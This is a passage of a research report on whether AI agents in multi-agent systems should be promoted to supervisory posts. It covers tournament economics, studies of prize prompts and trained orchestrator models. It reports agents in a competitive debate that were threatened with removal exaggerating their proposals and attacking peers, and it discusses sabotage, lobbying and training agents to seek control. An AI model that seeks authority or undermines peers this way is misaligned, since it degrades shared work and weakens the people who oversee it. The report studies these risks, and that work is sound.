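### What AGORA can establish about promotion

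Besides making the chair a prize, competition restricted information sharing, showed agents their relative scores and concentrated decisions in the chair. In the 11 competition runs where the chair never changed, the team still beat its counterpart with no structure nine times, and it scored 4.3 points higher on average across all 11. In the 16 runs where the chair did change, the team won seven times and lost nine, and it scored 1.0 point lower on average. The two groups are not directly comparable, because most of the runs without a change were on LoCoBench. Still, a good result under competition is not in itself evidence that promotion helps.

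AGORA does not compare the contest with appointing the web agent as chair from the start, so it does not isolate the contest's effect. Its best scores on the other two benchmarks, 87.2% on LoCoBench and 36.6% on OfficeQA Pro, came from all-strong teams under conformity, where the planner is the permanent chair.

The validation check in step 5 does not cover the new chair. Extending it to the rotation would have given each winner a short trial period, and would probably have detected the LoCoBench collapse. AGORA reverses other changes if a team that had solved 10 of 20 tasks falls to eight, and a team that solves 22.6% of its tasks would average only four or five.

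Evolution ran only once in each condition. The published margins of error come from testing the same evolved team three times, so they don't account for the chance that another run would promote a different agent. The time limit may also have favoured teams that dropped members, because up to six sessions shared the same processors and more agents meant slower responses. This can't explain most of the gain on GAIA, where the mixed team ran out of time in only 3.3% of sessions when it used SkillOpt and had no structure.

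AGORA also provides little evidence about ambition. The competition instructions for writing memos tell agents that their own track record counts, including their rate of catching errors. The instructions do not mention the chair, and the script ranks agents by other measures. The models' weights stayed fixed, so training played no part.

Hwang and colleagues did not measure sabotage or lobbying. They define a rate at which agents challenge their teammates' notes and proposals but report no values for it. A high rate would still be ambiguous, because a challenge can be honest criticism or an attack on a rival.

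### Systems that reward good agents in other ways

An earlier system, DyLAN, uses performance to decide which agents stay. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described it in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*. In a trial run, candidate agents answer a question over several rounds and rate each other's answers from the previous round. DyLAN then assigns credit backwards from the last round, so an early answer earns credit if agents that earned credit in later rounds rated it highly. The agents with the most credit form a smaller team for the real task.

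During that task, a separate language model ranks the agents and drops the weakest. The discussion ends once more than two-thirds of the agents agree. On a set of coding problems, DyLAN solved 82.9%, compared with 73.2% for a single call to the model, but used almost 17 calls per problem. Agents that perform well in DyLAN stay in the discussion but gain no authority over the other remaining agents, and the model that ranks them is not a contestant.

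*DRF* (2025) adapts DyLAN's ratings in a way that gives good agents some authority. It gives more weight to ratings from agents with a higher reputation, so an agent that performs well gains influence over the other agents' scores. The agent thus shares a supervisor's power to judge the next contest, but it gains no power to assign work.

OneManCompany imitates a firm more fully, with a human chief executive and AI employees. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Skills to Talent*, describe periodic evaluations, improvement plans for weak agents and automatic dismissal. The system's "internal promotion" procedure packages a successful agent's profile and skills for a marketplace, where other users can recruit a copy. The original agent keeps its position and gains no authority over its colleagues. Every new firm starts with a founding team that holds the management posts.

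On PRDBench, a benchmark of software projects, OneManCompany succeeded 84.67% of the time, about 15 percentage points above the best earlier system. Yu and colleagues gave it a single attempt with no earlier practice, so the score is weak evidence of whether evaluating and dismissing agents over time makes a firm better.

Elsewhere, a good record earns more work. In the scheme in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1 that affects its chance of getting future tasks. The new reputation is a weighted average of the old one and the latest score:

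new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × latest score

If λ is 0.8, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 that completes a task perfectly moves up to 0.6. Gradual updating lets agents recover from old mistakes, but it also lets a newly unreliable agent keep some of its standing for a while.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents more autonomy as their reputations improve. Agents that others don't yet trust would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with strong records would work with little intervention. The paper calls this "graduated authority", but the authority is over the agent's own work rather than over other agents. Whoever delegates a task could also set a private threshold of trust, so a good public record would not guarantee a high-stakes assignment.

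A few recent systems choose leaders or assign roles while running, but not as a reward for past work. The robots in *DynaHMRC* (2026) elect a leader at the start of a task and keep it until the end. They tend to vote for the most capable robot, usually one that can both move around and handle objects. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents elect leaders in a simulated social dilemma, and those whose assigned character favours rewarding the group win most often. Groups with elected leaders had 55.4% higher welfare than leaderless ones, but this does not show how they would compare with groups led by the best performer. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) measures how well each agent suits each role, but repeats this for every question, so no agent holds a lasting role.

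### Hierarchy that nobody assigns

Agents can also form a hierarchy without a contest or an appointment. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* reports experiments in which agents chose their own roles, and it defines hierarchy depth as the longest chain of dependence between agents. For groups of 32 or 64 agents, the average depth was 1.22 on the easiest tasks, 1.06 on the second-easiest and 1.56 on the hardest. Depth rose from one layer to two as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents. But an agent can build on another's output without being its subordinate, so depth is weak evidence of authority.

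In another set of runs, agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks according to their competence. This is closer to a promotion system, but no supervisory post emerged. The hierarchy stayed flat at every group size, although agents in larger groups specialised more.

The same research casts doubt on whether a group needs a supervisor. In one arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order, saw what their predecessors had produced and chose their own contributions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this arrangement scored 0.875 for quality, compared with 0.767 when one agent assigned all the roles. That agent was the first on the list, so the comparison does not show how a coordinator chosen for its performance would have done. The tasks were synthetic, and language models judged the answers.

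### Copying the best agents

An evolutionary system gives its winners offspring. It makes more copies of agents that do well and removes those that do badly. Garnier (2026), in *Agentic Hives*, gives a mathematical model of this process, in which agents belong to families such as planners or perception agents. If family *j* has *N*ⱼ members and adding one more would increase the system's welfare by *V*ⱼ after costs, the family grows at the rate

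d*N*ⱼ/d*t* = *V*ⱼ × *N*ⱼ

A family of 10 agents with a value of 0.1 therefore grows at a rate of one agent per unit of time. A negative value makes the family shrink. In the basic model, each extra member adds less than the one before, so growth eventually reduces *V*ⱼ to zero and the family stops expanding.

A separate orchestrator distributes computing power and memory among the families of planners. No planner takes over that job, however successful its family becomes. The model is theoretical, with numerical illustrations, so it does not show how language-model agents behave under such selection.

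Copying a winning agent can affect later behaviour much as training does, even if no model's weights change. Suppose the designer of the five-agent coding contest replaced agents B to E with copies of A. All five agents would then have whatever made A win, whether good instructions or a habit of undermining B. The designer would still have to decide which agent should direct the others.

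## How competition for a post changes effort

AGORA's instructions to its competing agents did not mention the chair, so Hwang and colleagues' results do not show whether the prospect of a supervisory post makes an agent work harder. In Lazear and Rosen's standard economic model of this effect in people, how hard workers try depends on the size of the prize, how burdensome they find effort, and how much luck affects the ranking. The model assumes that workers want the prize and find effort burdensome. Neither may be true of an AI agent, so experiments are needed to find out whether the model applies to agents.

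### A contest between two workers

Suppose A and B compete, and each one's output is effort, *e*, plus luck. The two luck terms are independent and average zero. Effort reduces a contestant's payoff by *c*·*e*²/2, so each extra unit reduces it by more than the one before, at a rate of *c*·*e*. The contestant with the higher output wins and receives *W* more than the loser.

A little more effort from A changes the result only if the contest would otherwise have been almost a tie. If A and B make the same effort, a near tie happens when their luck is almost equal. Let *g* be the probability density of the difference between the two luck terms, which measures how likely that difference is to fall close to a given value. Extra effort then raises A's chance of winning at a rate of *g*(0), and A's expected prize at a rate of *W*·*g*(0). A adds effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings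 in. B faces the same calculation, so in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing effort alone,

*c*·*e* = *W*·*g*(0)

If *c* = 1, *W* = 2 and each contestant's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the difference in their luck has a standard deviation of √2 and a density at zero of 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. Both contestants therefore choose an effort of about 0.56, which costs each of them 0.16. Each wins half the time, for an average gain of 1 over the loser's prize. Because their efforts are equal, neither improves their chance of winning, but the employer gets more output from both.

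Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. Raising both prizes by the same amount makes the contest more attractive to enter but doesn't make contestants work harder.

The employer can also make the gap too large. If a unit of output is worth 1, extra effort is worthwhile only up to *e* = 1, and reaching that level takes a gap of about 3.54. A wage of 1 per unit of output would produce the same effort. Lazear and Rosen prove that for workers who are indifferent to risk, the best tournament and the best payment by output are equally efficient, so an employer needs another reason to run a tournament. The formula leaves out sabotage, which is effort spent lowering the rival's output in order to win.

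### Why a contest needs luck

Luck matters less if the evaluator averages each contestant's results over several tasks. Suppose that keeping effort at *e* for the whole set of tasks lowers a contestant's utility by *c*·*e*²/2. Averaging over four tasks halves the standard deviation of luck, which doubles *g*(0) and therefore effort. Effort rises because near ties become more common, so effort is more likely to decide the result.

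| Tasks averaged | Standard deviation of luck | *g*(0) | Effort from the formula | Cost of that effort | Average gain over the loser's prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 2.26 | 2.55 | 1 |

With 16 tasks, each contestant following the formula would spend 2.55 on effort to gain 1 on average. Either would do better to make no effort and accept the loser's prize, so the formula no longer gives an equilibrium. In this example, that happens with seven or more tasks.

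The contestants cannot settle on zero effort either. If B makes none, A can win about 95% of the time with an effort of only 0.58. B would then gain by beating 0.58, and A by beating B's new level, until the effort needed is no longer worth making and one of them gives up. The other can then cut back, and the cycle starts again. No pair of fixed effort levels is stable, so the contestants do best by choosing their effort partly at random. Lazear and Rosen write, "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor."

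Adding tasks to a promotion tournament makes the better contestant more likely to win, but it can also make effort erratic. An employer who wants both effort and a good choice of manager therefore faces a trade-off. If the prize doesn't affect how hard AI agents work, their developer avoids this trade-off and can use as many tasks as the budget allows.

### When ranking works better than measuring

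Ranking people can be easier than measuring what they produce. Firms typically pay salespeople for their output, which is easy to observe, but an executive's effect on profits is hard to isolate, so Lazear and Rosen expect contests to be more common near the top of a firm. Similarly, it may be easier for a language model to pick the better of two research reports than to give each a meaningful score.

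Ranking also removes the effect of luck that everyone shares. Suppose a recession or a boom adds a common shock with a variance of 4 to every worker's output, while individual luck has a variance of 1. A worker paid by output bears a total variance of 5. In a contest between two workers, the common shock cancels out, leaving a variance of 2 from their individual luck. Without a common shock, payment by output is less risky, with a variance of 1 compared with 2 for the contest.

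*A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* analyses the choice between tournaments and individual contracts for one employer who is indifferent to risk and many workers who dislike it. The best individual contracts outperform the best tournament if no common shock affects all the workers' output, but the tournament does better if such a shock varies enough.

There is little reason to think an AI agent needs protection from risk, but common shocks can also mislead the evaluator. A batch of unusually hard tasks, an overloaded server or a strict judge lowers every agent's score and might leave none above a fixed threshold for promotion. A ranking is then more reliable, provided all the agents do the same tasks under the same conditions.

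### Unequal contestants

A contest produces less effort when one side is likely to win anyway. Suppose A is better at the job and starts the single-task contest with an advantage of 2 units of output. A near tie now requires B to be luckier than A by about 2 units, and the probability density at that difference in luck is only about 0.10. Extra effort is therefore unlikely to change the result for either contestant, so both cut their effort from 0.56 to 0.21, and A wins 92% of the time.

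*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) gets a similar result from a different formula, in which a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effective effort. If cheating makes one contestant's effort count double, for example, both contestants reduce their effort from 25% of the prize's value to about 22%.

When the employer knows who is better, a handicap can restore the incentive. Subtracting 2 from A's score would bring both contestants back to an effort of 0.56. But B would then win half the time, so the firm would often promote the weaker worker. A handicap is less of a problem when the prize is money, because the choice of winner does not affect the next year's work.

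Employers can also hold separate contests for stronger and weaker workers. Lazear and Rosen find that workers will not sort themselves this way when each worker's ability is known only to that worker, because weaker workers also prefer the stronger group's contest. Developers can sort agents more easily because they decide which agents compete and can test them first. They could hold one contest among large models and another among small ones, but if there is only one post, someone still has to choose between the winners.

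### Contests with several rounds

In an elimination contest, winning an early round brings the chance to compete for later prizes, so even a modest immediate prize can motivate people early on. Rosen showed in 1986 that, because finalists have no further round to reach, the top prize must be especially large to keep them working as hard as they did in earlier rounds.

The earlier example extends to a knockout contest with four equal workers, in which the semi-final losers get nothing. To produce an effort of 0.56 in the final, the winner's prize must exceed the runner-up's by 2. A finalist then expects the runner-up's prize plus an average gain of 1, minus 0.16 for effort. For the semi-finals to produce the same effort, reaching the final must also be worth 2, so the runner-up's prize has to be 1.16 and the winner's 3.16. Winning the final therefore raises a worker's prize by 2, while winning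 a semi-final raises it by 1.16. With more rounds, each win before the final would still add 1.16.

A developer could build a promotion ladder in a hierarchy of agents, where the best worker supervises a team and the best supervisor directs the other supervisors. If authority were the only prize, the developer would have to give the top agent disproportionately more of it to keep the finalists working hard. This would concentrate power for the sake of effort, even if the work did not require that concentration.

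### What effort and its cost mean for an agent

Lazear and Rosen's "effort" is an investment in skill that workers make early in their careers, before the contest. The nearest equivalent for a language model is training, and its developer makes that investment. Once the weights are fixed, effort can only mean what an agent does during the task: how many tokens it uses for reasoning, how often it checks its work, and how long it keeps trying after a failure.

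An agent's reasoning effort setting can make a large difference to its performance. In an auction pricing benchmark, *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, with the same weights, earned $266 with reasoning effort set to none and $1,936 with it set to high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that coding agents often checked more at higher settings. They also retrieved reference fixes more often, so part of the improvement could come from finding an existing answer instead of solving the problem.

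Agents that use more tokens do not always perform better. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), agents reliably wrote more code when they used more tokens, but their results did not reliably improve. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the teamwork scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 3.7 points.

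Kimi did especially badly on tasks that tested whether it would notice a problem in the shared workspace that no one was responsible for. It passed 52% of these test runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort, it wrote 26% more tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It concentrated on its assigned task and read less of the workspace. An evaluator would have reached opposite conclusions about how hard it was working depending on whether they counted tokens or tool calls.

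The cost of effort is harder to apply to agents. A person who works late gives up an evening, but the developer pays for an agent's tokens. A limited context window or token budget can make effort scarce for an agent, since tokens used to check one task are unavailable for another. The formula can't be used to predict how hard an agent will try unless something functions as a cost and something as a prize for the agent.

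A training program can add points for winning and subtract points for each token an agent uses. This puts the prize and the penalty for effort in the same units, and training then reinforces whichever level of effort scores best.

### Offering a model a prize

In experiments with fixed weights, offering a model a prize in the prompt has mostly had little or no effect on the quality of its work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times under each prompt. Accuracy averaged 68.1% when the prompt ruled out any payment and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 per correct answer. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference either.

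Belotti and colleagues conclude that models cannot vary their effort and always try as hard as their architecture allows. Results from effort settings contradict this, because the same model can do much more work on a task when a developer changes the setting. The experiment also left little room for a prize to help. Every prompt already told the model to be as accurate as possible, each response was a single answer of limited length, and models got all the additions right without a bonus.

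Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used tasks with more room for improvement and prizes chosen to suit each model. They first had seven models choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. From these choices they estimated how each model ranked the outcomes, and the rankings correctly predicted about 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

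Three language models compared the entries without seeing the prizes. Entries written for a prize the model ranked highly won 51.2% of untied comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help, and even a prize of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

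The judges could detect the improvement when the prompt asked directly for better work. Adding text that stressed the importance of the competition and of performing well gave a win rate of 76.8%, with reliable improvements in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling the model a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one gave a win rate of 61.2%. The better entries were often longer, but they also had deeper arguments and more fluent translations.

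Harmful prizes did lower the quality of entries. Entries whose success would support a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for a competition with no stated prize. A model trained to avoid gaining power might likewise do worse work when offered authority, although Zhou and Ackerman did not test this.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between which task models choose and how well they do it, in five older models. When one of two tasks came with a $1,000 reward, the models chose it 81% of the time on average, but the promise of $1,000 did not make them do a task better. With the reward, GPT-4o rated its motivation at 92 out of 100 instead of 82, while its performance, as judged by a language model, fell from 5.77 to 5.48 out of 7.

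Discouraging prompts, which presented the task as meaningless or too hard for the models, more consistently reduced the models' effort and the quality of their work. A promotion contest could therefore reduce losing agents' effort without increasing the winner's, if the losers learned from the prompt that their work no longer mattered.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes incentives that a prompt merely states from those built into the task. In tests of whether models manipulate others, stated incentives seemed to have no effect. A bargaining game could instead build in the incentive by subtracting an expected penalty from the model's payoff. An agent's promotion could also be built in if a script actually changed which agent was the supervisor and the winner kept a memory of having won. Researchers would still have to show that this made the agent work differently in the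 next contest.

### Telling a model that it has rivals

Rivalry could affect an agent even if the prize does not. Nahum and colleagues also added a sentence about competition to the prompt. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B performed no better with it, and GPT-4o and Mistral 7B performed slightly worse.

A more extreme form of rivalry had clearer effects. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four leading models of the time discussed a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, each agent was told in its prompt that there would be only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. This is close to a promotion tournament in reverse, because the agents compete to keep their place in the system.

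On questions that required a difficult web search, accuracy fell from 24% in an ordinary debate to 20%. On open-ended research questions, the average rating for factual accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.10 out of 1, and on persuasive essays it fell from 0.50 to 0.26. The agents exaggerated the merits of their proposals, attacked their peers and used more alarming language. They became far more combative on the open-ended tasks than on the web searches, which had correct answers.

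Ma and colleagues found that feedback from a fair judge reduced this behaviour and made the open-ended answers more accurate. But accuracy on the web searches fell further, from 20% to 10%. They suggest that the feedback made the agents converge too early, when the searches required more speculative guesses.

These results may not conflict with the null results for prizes. The debate prompt told agents that they could win only if the evaluator adopted their proposal, which gave them a new goal as well as an incentive. They could also see and answer each other's proposals, unlike the writers in Zhou and Ackerman's competition. The threat changed what the agents put their effort into, but there is no sign that it made them try harder at the task.

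### Why not just ask for more effort?

A developer who wants an agent to work harder can tell it to, or raise its effort setting. There is better evidence for both methods than for offering a prize, and neither requires giving an agent authority over other agents.

Lazear and Rosen's own reasoning supports this objection. They argue that an employer who can monitor effort cheaply and reliably does best to pay for it directly. Tournaments are useful because workers can hide how hard they are working. An agent can hide much less, since the surrounding software can log every token and tool call. Kimi's results show that such logs are only a partial solution, but a developer can still learn far more from them than most managers know about their staff.

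Instructions also have limits, because a model's response to them depends on its training. Telling a model to "check your work carefully" is of little use if it has not learned how to check that kind of work. Teaching it requires a signal that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones, and competition can provide one, especially when attempts are easier to compare than to score. In group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, a model attempts the same task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The task's difficulty affects every attempt, so it cancels out, as a common shock does in a tournament.

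Developers who need a training signal have reason to compare attempts at a task, but they can do this by scoring the attempts, without giving any agent authority. The need for a signal therefore doesn't justify making control over other agents the reward. Doing so would also risk training the model to seek that control.

### Authority as a prize for people

People often want authority for more than the pay that comes with it. In an experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), one player in each pair had the right to choose a project for both and could hand that right to the other. The players could then put in effort to find out which projects paid well. Many kept the right even when giving it away would have earned them more money. Players in control also worked harder than was profitable, while many of their subordinates did too little.

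People may keep control because they value it for its own sake or because they dislike the risks of depending on someone else. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Each option amounted to a lottery over payments, and participants later priced the two lotteries with no decision attached. Most valued the lottery from delegating more highly, which means they had been willing to give up money to keep the decision.

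In the tournament model, this preference makes *W* larger than the difference in pay, so a firm can motivate some workers with a supervisory post that brings no raise.

These experiments are not evidence that an AI agent values authority. Whether a model values it depends on its training, and asking the model if it would like to be a supervisor would not answer the question. Zhou and Ackerman's models had consistent preferences that did not affect how well they wrote, and Nahum and colleagues' models chose paid tasks but did not do them better.

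A direct test could give the same agent the same programming tasks with one of three prompts. One would offer the top scorer authority over the other agents, one would offer nothing, and one would ask for the agent's best work. The promotion would have to be real, and the agents would have to remember several contests, so that they could respond to their experience of the post as well as to its description. If the offer of authority improved the code no more than asking did, a developer would have no reason to use the post as an incentive.

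## Whether the best worker makes a good supervisor

Even if the prospect of a supervisory post does not make agents work harder, a promotion tournament could be a good way to fill the post. But the winner may have been lucky, and may be no better at the work than the agents it beat. Or it may be the best worker but lack the skills a supervisor needs. A longer contest makes a lucky win less likely, but it can't show whether the winner can supervise, because it only measures the same work more precisely.

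### Mistaking luck for ability

Suppose the five coding agents are equally good, and each solves 60% of such tasks in the long run. If each agent attempts 20 tasks, the highest of the five scores will average about 73%. The evaluator therefore promotes an agent that seems to solve 73% of its tasks but will solve about 60% of the next batch.

This fall is regression to the mean, and it would happen even if the winner kept coding as before. A drop in its results after promotion is therefore not evidence that the new job harmed its work. To measure the effect of the promotion, a developer would first have to score the winner on fresh tasks and use that score as the baseline.

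Lazear argued in 2004 that regression to the mean can explain why promoted people often seem to disappoint. In his model, a worker's output is lasting ability plus temporary luck, and the firm promotes workers whose output passes a standard. Those who pass have had better luck than average, and the luck doesn't last. A firm that understands this sets a higher standard, but the people it promotes still do worse afterwards, on average, than they did before. A firm running an ordinary tournament can't raise the standard, because it promotes whoever comes first.

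When the agents are equally good, promoting a lucky one does little harm, since any of the others would have done just as well. Luck leads to worse choices when the agents differ. Suppose their long-run success rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On 20 tasks, luck adds a standard deviation of about 11 points, so most of the variation in scores is luck. The best estimate of an agent's long-run success rate is then approximately

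estimated rate = 60% + *r* × (score − 60%)

where *r* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between agents. With 20 tasks, *r* is about 0.17, so an agent that scores 75% probably has a long-run rate of about 63%.

| Tasks per agent | *r* | Average top score | Winner's average long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 74% | 62.4% |
| 80 | 0.46 | 69% | 63.9% |
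| 200 | 0.68 | 67% | 64.8% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 65.8% | 65.8% |

Choosing an agent at random would give an average of 60%. A contest with 20 tasks therefore achieves less than half of the possible improvement, while one with 200 tasks achieves more than 80% of it. The longer contest also produces a lower top score, so a developer who compares contests by their winners' scores would wrongly prefer the shorter one.

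### Reputations built on chance

An evaluator that uses this formula can correct for luck, but a language model reading a list of successes and failures may mistake luck for talent. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, tested this with agents that shared the same model and instructions and were identified by numbers instead of names. In each round, every agent got a random job, such as data scientist, manager or janitor, and had an 80% chance of success whatever the job. The agents saw one another's results, exchanged messages and eventually assessed which jobs suited which agents.

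Across all the runs, the assessments were spread almost evenly, as they should have been. But in a single run that Guo and Xu show in detail, the agents strongly associated particular colleagues with particular jobs, with scores of 0.8 to 1.0 for some pairs. The associations differed from run to run because they came from chance events early on.

Some runs continued with an AI boss that assigned jobs based on the agents' history. With the boss, an index of how strongly the agents shared biases (maximum 1) was about 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 under random assignment. The boss did not strengthen stereotypes in every model. A language model that assessed the logs found strong stereotypes in 96% of the Gemini runs with a boss and 98% of those without one.

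A high success rate makes such beliefs hard to correct. If the boss decides that agent 3 is a natural data scientist and gives it that job five times, agent 3 has a one-in-three chance of succeeding every time. Any other agent would have had the same chance, but the boss has no reason to try one.

These beliefs did not harm the work in Guo and Xu's experiment because every assignment was equally good. They could do harm in a series of promotion tournaments if the supervisor assigns the tasks. An agent that won the first contest by luck could then get the tasks that suit it best and so win the next contest too. Giving every contestant the same tasks would prevent this.

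### Promoting for the wrong ability

The Peter principle takes its name from a satirical 1969 book by Peter and Hull. They wrote that "in a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". If a firm promotes people for doing their current job well, they keep rising until they reach a job they do badly, and then they stay there.

Benson and colleagues tested whether firms promote the best workers over those who would make the best managers. They used records from 131 US firms from 2005 to 2011, covering 38,843 sales workers, of whom 1,553 became managers. They compared each worker's sales over the previous 12 months with those of others in the same firm. They measured managers by how the same subordinates' sales changed when those subordinates moved from one manager to another, so that a manager got no credit for taking over a strong team.

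Firms favoured their best salespeople for promotion. A worker with twice the sales of a colleague was 32% more likely to become a manager in a given month. Being the top seller in a team added 0.66 percentage points to a monthly chance of promotion that averaged 0.23%. Rank below first place made little difference, so these promotions worked much like a tournament with one prize.

Workers who sold more before promotion made worse managers. Among 1,039 promoted workers, doubling a manager's earlier sales was associated with a 6.1% fall in each subordinate's sales. For a typical team of five, that adds up to almost a third of one worker's sales. The estimate is imprecise and falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It was slightly larger and passed the threshold among the 792 managers who took over a team with none of their former teammates.

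Regression to the mean does not explain this result. If high sales were only luck, good and bad sellers would make equally good managers on average. The measure of management is also based on other people's sales, not the manager's own.

Selection is a more serious problem. A firm that promotes a weak seller may have noticed some other talent, so the weak sellers it promotes may be much better managers than the ones it passes over. Benson and colleagues therefore examined borderline promotions. Firms promote more people in some months than in others, and the researchers used this variation to estimate the quality of managers who would not have been promoted in a month with fewer promotions. Among these managers, too, the strongest sellers managed worst.

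Benson and colleagues estimate that choosing people purely for their expected quality as managers would have raised average managerial quality by 30%. The number of colleagues a worker had shared sales with helped predict that quality. Firms did not consistently promote workers who had shared sales with many colleagues, perhaps because workers who knew that collaboration counted could easily have manipulated the measure by sharing credit with colleagues who had done nothing.

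### Why firms do it anyway

A firm may accept worse managers if the hope of promotion makes everyone else sell more. The evidence fits this explanation. Firms gave sales less weight in promotions when managers led larger teams, where a bad manager would do more harm, and when workers already had strong financial incentives to sell.

A firm could reward good work with a bonus without putting the wrong person in charge, so it needs another reason to use promotion. Fairburn and Malcomson suggested one in 2001. When nobody outside the team can verify performance, a manager who hands out bonuses may give them to subordinates who lobby or do favours. Promoting the wrong person hurts the manager more, because the manager's own results depend partly on how well that person does the new job. Rewarding workers with promotion therefore makes lobbying less effective, but the firm may promote people it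 would not have chosen if it were only filling the post.

These reasons are weaker for AI agents. In experiments so far, offering a model a prize has rarely improved its work. If the hope of promotion doesn't make agents work harder, a developer gains no extra effort by promoting the best worker instead of the best supervisor. Lobbying could still be a problem, but a developer can reduce it by using a script to score contestants, and the script can score how well they supervise just as it can score how well they code.

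### Models trained to supervise

The sales evidence would not matter for AI if language models used the same abilities for working and supervising. In the Hierarchical Game experiment, cooperative players were not always good managers. More detailed evidence comes from systems with a model trained specifically to direct others.

Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train a Leader*, trained a small model to lead three others of similar size. Each of the three proposes a solution to a problem. The leader reads the solutions and writes its own answer, which the team uses to revise its work. This process runs for five rounds in all. During training, the leader got a point for each correct answer and a further reward for using the right format.

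Estornell and colleagues also gave the leader role to a model trained to solve problems alone, which is close to promoting a good worker. The table shows accuracy on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and MATH (competition mathematics).

| Training | Role in the test | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To solve alone | Working alone | 74.2 | 79.1 | 71.2 |
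| To solve alone | Leading the team | 74.2 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| To lead | Working alone | 75.7 | 85.5 | 72.9 |
| To lead | Leading the team | 78.2 | 88.2 | 76.2 |

The team raised the accuracy of the model trained to lead by about three points, but it barely helped the model trained to solve alone. Ordinary training had therefore not taught the skill of using other agents' answers. The two skills still overlap, because training to lead also made the model better at working alone. This leader only judges and combines answers. It does not split up the task or decide which agent does what.

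The Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters, has a job closer to a human manager's. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained to direct seven other models, including the much larger GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each problem, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a subtask, the worker that will do it and the earlier results that worker can see. A plan earned 1 point if it led to a correct final answer, 0.5 if the answer was wrong and nothing if the software could not read the plan.

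After training on 960 problems, the Conductor averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best of its workers. Its advantage was larger on four benchmarks where every worker had a tight output limit. There it scored 72.4%, compared with 64.1% for the best worker. Its performance depended on the quality of its instructions as well as its choice of workers. When Nielsen and colleagues retrained it to choose the workers but give them all the same general instruction, its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 64.3% to 58.6%.

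They then gave the Conductor's job to two of the large models without training them for it. The table compares how well each model did when working alone and when in charge of a team of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, alone (%) | LiveCodeBench, directing (%) | GPQA Diamond, alone (%) | GPQA Diamond, directing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
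| GPT-5 | 82.9 | 67.4 | 82.3 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2 | 70.3 | 84.8 | 87.6 |
| Trained Conductor | – | 83.9 | – | 87.5 |

A coding contest would have put GPT-5 in charge, but Gemini directed coding better despite being a much weaker coder. On the science questions, Gemini was better both alone and in charge, so promoting the better worker would have been the right choice. The scores for working alone are the best that Nielsen and colleagues could find or produce, some of them from public leaderboards, so they may overstate the models' ability. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two models as directors.

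GPT-5 and Gemini directed coding badly partly because they misjudged their workers. For example, they did not realise that Claude was weaker at LiveCodeBench problems. When GPT-5 could use all seven workers, its score fell to 50.9%. It gave weak models unsuitable roles, such as making the final check, where they often spoiled the format of the answer. The trained Conductor had learned which workers to use from the results of its plans. A newly promoted agent might therefore supervise better if it could see how each worker had done on similar tasks.

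*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator, called a puppeteer, that chooses which agent acts next and when to stop but writes no instructions. Its reward is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for the computing power used. With large models as workers, training the puppeteer raised the average score on four benchmarks from 0.69 to 0.77, while token use generally fell. With small models, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and the score fell on two of the four benchmarks.

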